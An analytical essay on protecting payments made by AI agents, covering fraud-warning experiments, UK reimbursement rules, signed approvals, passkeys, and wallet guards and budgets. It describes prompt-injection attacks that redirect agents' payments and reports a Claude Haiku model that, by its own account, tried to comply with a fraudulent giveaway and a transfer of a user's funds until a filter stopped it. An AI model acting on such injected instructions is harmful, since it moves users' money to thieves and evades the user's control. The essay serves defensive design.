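Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested several ways to interrupt a deceived payer in an experiment with a simulated banking app. They explain in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* that a real trial might need many millions of payments, because fraud is so rare. In the simulation, 8,958 UK adults completed three payment tasks: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax demand. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. Participants earned money for making the legitimate payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

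Some participants saw messages that stressed how much they could lose or appealed to social norms. These reduced the share who fell for the fraud by 18% compared with an ordinary banking app. The effect faded with exposure and was no longer statistically significant when the fraud came third. Another version of the app asked for more information about the payment, showed warnings only when the risk seemed high, and added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. People who used it were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud. The benefit of the buttons did not fade, and reached 94% when the fraud came third.

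If genuine payments went through as often as before, an 18% reduction would multiply the odds that a completed payment was genuine by about 1.2, and an 81% reduction by about 5.3. This large difference comes from a change that costs the payer nothing. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who already distrust a fraudster may still need an easy way out, and that postponing a payment weakens the time pressure fraudsters rely on.

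The size of the effect may not carry over to real banking. In the experiment, a third of the payments were fraudulent, the fraudulent ones always contained clues, and nobody was on the phone urging the participant to hurry. The experiment also combined the option to postpone with the other buttons, so it doesn't show the effect of a delay alone.

UK banks can hold some suspicious payments for up to 72 hours, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Frontier Economics' evaluation of the country's APP fraud policies did not cover payment delays or name checks. Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey in which 75% of UK adults doubted that such delays work, and only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings. An anti-fraud company commissioned the survey, which measured opinions rather than losses.

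A delay seems most likely to help when a caller tells the victim that her savings are in danger and she must move them within the hour, because three days give her time to phone her bank. A delay will probably help less against a romance or investment scam, which the victim may believe in for months or years.

### Whether higher stakes make people check

A fee that is large compared with the task may still prompt a sincerely mistaken user to check the action. Someone who has to pay €50 to send €100 will probably wonder why, and may then notice that the recipient is wrong. The banking experiment offers some support for this, since its messages about potential losses drew attention to the stakes and reduced fraud a little, but it did not test a fee.

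Losses from real frauds suggest that high stakes often aren't enough to make people notice a deception. In UK Finance's 2025 figures, the average investment scam cost the victim about £14,900. The average case of CEO fraud, in which someone impersonates a company's chief executive to get an urgent payment, cost more than £28,000. These figures include only people who paid, so they don't show how many others checked because the sum was large. Still, thousands of people sent far more than any plausible fee without discovering the deception.

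A fee big enough to startle the baker would exceed the €5 that the agent's help is worth to her, so she would stop using the agent for ordinary invoices too.

A change in UK law provides an indirect test. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, a bank can deduct £50 or £100 unless the victim is vulnerable. If people are careful because they fear losing money, this protection should have made them less careful.

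Reimbursement doesn't seem to have made consumers less careful. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found no evidence that changes in consumer behavior affected the amount of fraud. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment* (2026) reports that the regulator also saw no sign of significant moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the loss. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, according to PSR (2026). This is a weak test, however, because the policy could only make consumers less careful if they knew about it, and only 24% did.

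The rules had a clearer effect on the banks. The sending and receiving banks now split the cost of reimbursement, so both have a reason to stop fraudulent transfers. Frontier Economics found that the banks strengthened their controls, and that the value of APP scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023. That is a reduction of £73 million a year, compared with £44–56 million in extra annual costs for the banks. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But fraud fell most at the firms where it had been most common, which suggests the rules were at least partly responsible.

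UK Finance's totals rose despite this fall, probably in part because it counts scams differently. The PSR explains that Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the payment was made, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Many investment scams in the 2025 figures probably began before the rules took effect. UK Finance also counts international payments and payments by larger companies. The evaluation covers only the first year, so the increase in 2026 may include a real rise in new fraud.

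This experience suggests that a cost can reduce deception when it falls on someone who can detect the deception. A bank can see that an account is new or has received money from other victims, but charging a deceived customer more doesn't give her that information.

### Slips, false beliefs and misread requests

A safeguard can reveal an error only if it shows the user something that conflicts with what she believes. The table applies this to the baker's case, assuming she pays any fee by hand.

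| Error | Would a flat fee reveal it? | Would a delay? | Would a plain statement of the consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types €18,400 for €1,840 | No, the fee is the same for both | Only if she looks at the payment again | Yes, if she reads the amount |
| She takes a fraudster's account for her supplier's | No | Sometimes, if she talks to someone in the meantime | Only if it includes a fact she doesn't know |
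| The agent pays every open invoice when she asked for October's | Perhaps, if it charges her once per invoice | Only if she gets a notice of the payments | Yes, if she reads the list |

For a slip, the statement should present the amount in a way that makes the error easy to notice. "€18,400" has only one more zero than "€1,840", and someone who has just typed it may see what she expects to see, as the Citigroup trader did. "Ten times your last payment to this supplier" is harder to overlook. A 1% fee would also give her a clue, because €184 is a surprising charge on a €1,840 invoice, but the fee only repeats the amount in another form. If she still misses the error, a limit based on her usual payments could stop the transfer.

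Stating the payment plainly does not correct a user's false belief, because "Pay €1,840 to your flour supplier" is exactly what the deceived baker wants to do. She needs information from outside, such as the name on the account or a call to the supplier on a number she already had. Another person can also provide it. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and returned to their bank in April 2025 because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The bank could not have detected the fraud from the customers' willingness to pay, since they had already paid once. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. UK Finance estimates that such calls by bank staff prevented losses of £58.8 million that year.

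An agent's misreading should be the easiest of these errors to reveal to the user, because she knows what she asked for. A list of four invoices will surprise a baker who asked the agent to pay one. The list has to come from the bank's pending transfers, since an agent that misunderstood her could describe all four as "October's invoice". Even then she may let some errors through, as Yan's participants often did.

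## Approvals tied to one action, and what a price adds

Showing a user the bank's own list of payments helps only if the payments she approves are the ones that run. Otherwise, a hijacked agent might show her one transfer and make another, or answer the approval request itself. Cryptographic signatures can prevent both, and they work equally well against thefts of any size. A fee has to grow with the theft, because a thief will pay it whenever his expected gain *sG* is larger. But if he needs a signature from a key in the user's phone, he has to steal the key or get her to sign, no matter how much he is willing to pay.

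### A code for one payment

When a customer pays online in the EU, her bank often has to check her identity in two ways, for example with a password and her phone. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, adds that the check must belong to one particular payment. For the baker's flour invoice, this means:

1. The bank makes her aware that she is paying €1,840 and who will receive it.
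2. It generates an authentication code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. Before it pays, it checks that the code matches the amount and payee she agreed to.
4. If either has changed, the code is invalid.

The bank must also protect the details on the customer's screen from tampering throughout the process. The regulation doesn't require a particular technology, but its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, describes a simple version in which the bank texts the payment details and the code together, and the customer checks the details.

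If an injected command replaces the supplier's account with a stranger's after the baker has received her code, the code no longer matches the transaction and the bank refuses the payment. A fee receipt would have been valid for either account.

The rule covers only the amount and the payee, and it is looser for several payments at once. If the baker approves a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. As worded, the rule does not require the code to be specific to each payee's share, so an agent that moved €1,000 from one supplier's payment to another's might leave the code valid. The rule also does not apply to deleting files or emailing outsiders.

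The EU is preparing to replace these payment rules. Member states approved the agreed text of the new rules on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected banks to have to comply in the first half of 2028.

### How a passkey signs, and what it doesn't show

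A passkey is a common way to make a digital signature. When the baker registers one with her bank, her phone creates two linked keys. The bank stores the public key, which can only check signatures, and the phone keeps the private key, which makes them. Some passkeys also sync to her other devices. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, describes what happens when she later uses it:

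1. The bank's web page sends a challenge, normally a random number that the bank uses only once.
2. The browser finds her phone and passes on the challenge with the address of the site that asked.
3. The phone shows her which account and site the request concerns, and asks for a fingerprint or similar gesture.
4. The phone signs data that includes the challenge and the site's address.
5. The bank looks up her public key and checks the signature.

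An old signature can't be reused because each challenge is different, and a signature made on a fake site fails because it contains that site's address. To tie the signature to a payment, the bank can compute the challenge from the amount, the payee and a random number. A signature on that challenge can't approve any other payment.

But the phone doesn't show her what the challenge stands for. An attacker who controls the page can display "€1,840 to your flour supplier" while she signs a challenge for a transfer to him. The bank would then have her genuine signature approving a payment she never saw. She also needs a trusted display, a screen that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter and that takes its details from the payment she is about to sign.

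W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) puts this display in the browser. A merchant passes the browser the bank's challenge, the payee and the amount. The browser shows the payee and amount in its own window, which code on the web page can't bypass, and includes them in the data that the passkey signs. The bank can then compare what she saw with the payment it is about to make. The specification was still a draft in July 2026, and it covers only payments. The browser's window protects her better from a malicious page than from an agent that controls her whole computer. A separate phone is safer against such an agent, unless the agent can operate the phone too.

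### Two tests for an approval

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly what runs. The table applies these two tests to some of the safeguards discussed so far.

| Safeguard | Can a hijacked agent produce it? | Does it cover exactly what runs? |
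|---|---|---|
| A fee from the agent's wallet | Yes | No, unless the payment names the action |
| "Yes" typed in the agent's chat | Yes, if it can write there as the user | No |
| A passkey used to sign in | No, if the key is out of its reach | No, it covers the whole session |
| A passkey that signs the details on a trusted display | No, if the key is out of its reach | Yes |

The typed "yes" is weaker than it looks because the agent writes the question. The agent can ask "Shall I pay the flour supplier?" and then pay someone else, and the "yes" itself doesn't identify the payee. Anyone else who can post in the chat may also be able to answer.

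Even when an approval passes both tests, the person giving it can approve a harmful payment that the screen describes truthfully. Without binding, an attacker can bypass that person, so a false request is as likely to succeed as a genuine one. With binding, *f* becomes the share of false requests that the person would approve. This share was 86% among Anthropic's testers and 40% among those of Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action, so even a perfect signature could be fairly weak evidence of what someone meant.

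### Checking the transaction as it runs

The effect of some actions can change between approval and execution even when nobody alters the command. If an agent sells cryptocurrency at the market price, the amount the user receives depends on the price when the sale executes, and an attacker may be able to move that price. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this state drift and describes a wallet designed to withstand it.

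The agent proposes a transaction but doesn't hold the signing key. A separate program, the guard, simulates the transaction on a copy of the ledger, then checks it against the owner's policy at every price within 0.5% of the current one. In the tests, the policy allowed payments only to listed people, up to a cap for each. It also limited unexplained losses to 3% of a trade's value plus $25, and to $5,000 per session.

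If the transaction passes, the guard attaches conditions to it, such as the minimum the payee must receive, and signs the transaction and conditions together. The wallet runs the transaction and checks the conditions in one indivisible step. If a condition fails, the whole transaction is undone.

Ghosh tested the guard in 140 harmful and 120 harmless scripted scenarios.

| Defense | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total taken by attackers or destroyed |
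|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of permitted contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker acted after the check. The simulation missed all 50 because its predictions, though accurate when made, no longer held. The full system left the attacker with nothing. In ten of them, the wallet sent the right amount to the right person, but the currency's owner had just raised its transfer fee, so the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of the money. Only the condition on what the payee received caught this. An approval of "$1,000 to Alice" may therefore have to cover the amount Alice receives as well as the amount that leaves the wallet.

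The nine attacks that succeeded all used many small trades. Each trade lost about 1.8%, within the 3% allowance, so no check of a single trade could reject them. The session limit kept the attacker's gain below $4,800, compared with up to $10,800 without the guard.

Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model operated the wallet, each attempting ten tasks. Six tasks contained an injection. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, and neither paid a bogus fee that a tool had demanded. Opus also refused a fraudulent giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of the user's funds. Haiku, by its own account, tried to comply with both, but the safety filter of the program running it stopped the calls. Both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge (a service for moving currency between networks) because the documentation recommended it. The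 guard refused both proposals.

These episodes are few, and the models knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful. Ghosh designed both the scripted attacks and the defense, so the percentages don't predict how the guard would do against real thieves. The guard refused the fake bridge because money left without anything coming back, and it would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason unless the owner had listed it. The arrangement also fails if the agent can get the key.

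Another experiment in the paper suggests that simulation results can mislead an automated reviewer. Ghosh had a Claude model judge transactions, sometimes with the simulation's results. In one attack, the attacker swapped an exchange's code after the check. The reviewer approved two of five such transactions without the simulation's results and all five with them, because the simulation showed nothing wrong.

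### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

For ordinary card purchases, Mastercard has developed a system called Verifiable Intent with Google. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the draft specification, it links up to three signed records:

- The card provider signs a record that connects the user to a key on her device. It lasts about a year.
- The user's device signs either a final purchase or a set of limits. A final purchase stays valid for about 15 minutes, while limits can last from a day to 30 days and name the agent's key.
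- If the user set limits, the agent signs the purchase it has chosen. One part goes to the payment network and the other to the merchant, and each part refers to the same checkout. This record lasts about five minutes.

In the draft specification's example, a user tells her agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. If an injected instruction makes the agent try to spend $400 or pay another shop, the purchase breaks a limit that software can check at payment, and the network can refuse it. If the agent buys a racket in the wrong size, the payment goes through, because the specification treats size, color, brand and product name as information only.

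Verifiable Intent can therefore prevent a payment that breaks a limit on the amount, payee or merchant, if somebody checks the limit and refuses the payment. For the rest of what the user wanted, it only keeps a record. Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), mostly describes it as a record that nobody can secretly change and that helps settle disputes. The specification doesn't cover dispute resolution, so the record can show that the user asked for a medium racket, but it doesn't determine who pays for the large one.

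*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) draws the same boundary for signed mandates in general. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' purchases, treats a valid Verifiable Intent record as evidence only that the agent could pay.

### Evidence of a human behind the agent

A website's operator may only want to know that an agent acts for some person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a passkey-like credential for this. A person signs a mandate that specifies the agent's key, the sites it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. Each time the agent acts, it signs the action together with a hash of the mandate, a counter that only goes up and two yes-or-no flags. The first flag means that the agent is within its mandate, and the second that a human approved this specific action. If the second flag is set, the agent must also supply the person's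 passkey signature on that action.

The first flag is much weaker evidence of intent than the second, because it can show only that someone signed a set of limits at some point. If an injected email hijacks the agent an hour later, perhaps while the person is asleep, the agent can still truthfully report that it is within its mandate.

Proof that a human exists also doesn't show who that human is or what he wants. A thief is human too, and can sign a mandate for his own agent. Such proof could still help a site that wants to limit each person to one account or hold someone responsible for abuse. But for a payment from the baker's account, the bank needs her signature on that payment, which the second flag provides.

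### Limits that follow the risk

Asking for a signature on every action would use up the user's attention, so most actions need some other safeguard. The simplest one that uses money is a budget. If an agent can spend at most €200 a day and its user would notice a theft within a week, she can lose at most €1,400, however clever the attack. A budget is not evidence of intent, but it limits the loss from a mistake about intent, as the session limit did in Ghosh's tests.

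Limits can also adapt to the task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2004 report to the US government that proposed basing access to information on measured risk. Its system keeps a running total of the risks an agent takes during a task, because a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, an injected log entry might make an agent restart a service over and over, keeping it offline even though each restart is allowed.

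A language model extracts the explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer. The system derives the other limits, which are thresholds, from harmless past runs of similar tasks. For example, the default threshold for tool calls is the number that 95% of those runs did not exceed. The system blocks any action that breaks an explicit limit. If the agent exceeds a threshold, the system pauses it and asks it to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half.

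On the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering the share of tasks completed. On the other three, the rate fell to 1.4% or less. A 16.5% success rate would still be far too high for a bank that relied on this alone. The threshold also gives weak protection because it rises after every pause, more than tripling after three, and the agent that reconsiders may be the one the attacker has hijacked. For consequential actions, sending the question to the user would be safer, and Du and colleagues suggest this as an option.

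Their thresholds count calls and text, which are only indirectly related to harm, but they note that developers can add measures suited to their field. A payment service could use the expected loss, the chance that a payment is wrong multiplied by the money it would lose. A small payment to a regular supplier would then use almost none of the allowance, and a large one to a stranger would use a lot.

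*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that avoids some approval requests by tracking which of its information comes from untrusted sources. It can take a consequential action without asking if nothing untrusted contributed to the decision. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier system of the same kind. The evaluation assumed that people would approve every request, so it measured how often the agent interrupted them but not how often mistakes occurred.

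Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. For an email with ten tasks, she answers one question instead of ten, but her approval is no longer tied to one action. It covers whatever the email leads the agent to do, including following any instructions hidden in white text one pixel high.

### Deposits from people who write to agents

An attacker who spends the user's money still has to get the agent to read his text. A service could require a deposit from strangers whose messages the agent will act on, and keep the deposit if a message turns out to contain an attack.

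The deposit had to exceed about $42 to deter the thief with a 5% chance of stealing $500, which is a lot to ask of an unknown sender with an invoice. If a budget prevents the agent from spending more than $30 without a signed approval, an attempt is worth only $1.50 to him on average. With the same 60% chance of losing the deposit, anything above $2.50 would deter him. An honest sender who wrongly loses a $2.50 deposit once in 100 messages would pay an average of 2.5 cents per message.

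The deposit would also limit how many messages an attacker could send. Sending the same injection to 10,000 agents would require $25,000 in deposits, which the attacker couldn't reuse until the service returned them. A fee or a computational puzzle for each message could also slow the attacker down, but honest senders would never get the money or computing time back.

Hidden text is easier to judge after a theft than before one, because the service can keep the message and examine it when the user complains. Stolen accounts are a harder problem, because an attacker who writes from the flour supplier's mailbox risks the supplier's deposit instead of his own, much as spammers used other people's computers to solve puzzles. Most web pages an agent reads also have no deposit attached.

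Merchants may be the best candidates for posting a deposit. A payment network already knows who they are and handles their money, so it could withhold some of it if a merchant falsely claimed in a listing that a cheaper product had sold out. To check this, the network would need a record of what the agent read, such as the displayed listings recorded by the defense that researchers tested on AP2. A merchant's deposit is evidence about the merchant and doesn't show what the customer wanted.

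### A grocery order and a large transfer

Suppose a user asks her agent to order about $40 of groceries every week and, today, to pay $4,000 to a builder she has never paid before. The agent's help is worth $5 to her in each case.

| | $40 grocery order | $4,000 transfer to a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| $3 fee for each action | Costs her $156 a year and stops no hijacking | Adds $3 to a $4,000 theft |
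| $60 weekly budget at two chosen grocers | Goes through without a question | Refused, even if it is genuine |
| Signed approval of the exact payment | Needs a new approval if the total changes | Goes through only for the amount and payee she signed |

The fee does not deter a thief who hijacks the agent, because the agent pays it from her account. If thieves had to pay it themselves, $3 would deter one with a 5% chance of diverting the grocery money, since the attempt would be worth only $2 to him. An attempt on the transfer with the same chance of success would be worth $200, and she would not accept a fee high enough to deter it.

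The budget works well for the groceries. A hijacked agent could waste up to $60 a week, but the money would go to a grocer she had chosen, so a thief would gain little unless he could change the delivery address. The budget doesn't work for the transfer, because it blocks payment to the builder as well as to a thief. If she raised it to $4,060 and allowed new payees, a hijacked agent could send the full amount to a stranger.

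A signed approval suits the transfer. Her phone shows the amount, the payee and the fact that she has never paid this account before, and she confirms with a fingerprint. If the agent or anyone else then changes the amount or the account, the signature is invalid. Signed approvals are a nuisance for groceries, because she has to approve the order again if the shop replaces her eggs with a brand that costs 80 cents more. She could avoid this by approving a maximum amount, but she would then be setting a budget.

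Asking her for approval is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than her time costs. Suppose one grocery order in 1,000 is wrong, and one transfer to a new payee in 100, and that each wrong payment loses the full amount. The expected loss is 4 cents for the groceries and $40 for the transfer. If her time is worth $30 an hour, an eight-second approval costs about 7 cents, more than it could save on groceries. Spending a full minute on the transfer costs 50 cents, which is worthwhile if she catches more than one in 80 of the wrong transfers, or 1.25%. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that is still well above 1.25%.

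The service can therefore let through orders within the budget and ask for a signature on anything outside it. If someone forges the builder's invoice and she believes it, she will approve a payment to the wrong account. A deposit from the sender would have to exceed $333 to deter a thief with a 5% chance of getting $4,000, and an honest builder might not put down that much to send a bill. For this payment, she would do better to call the builder on a number she already has.
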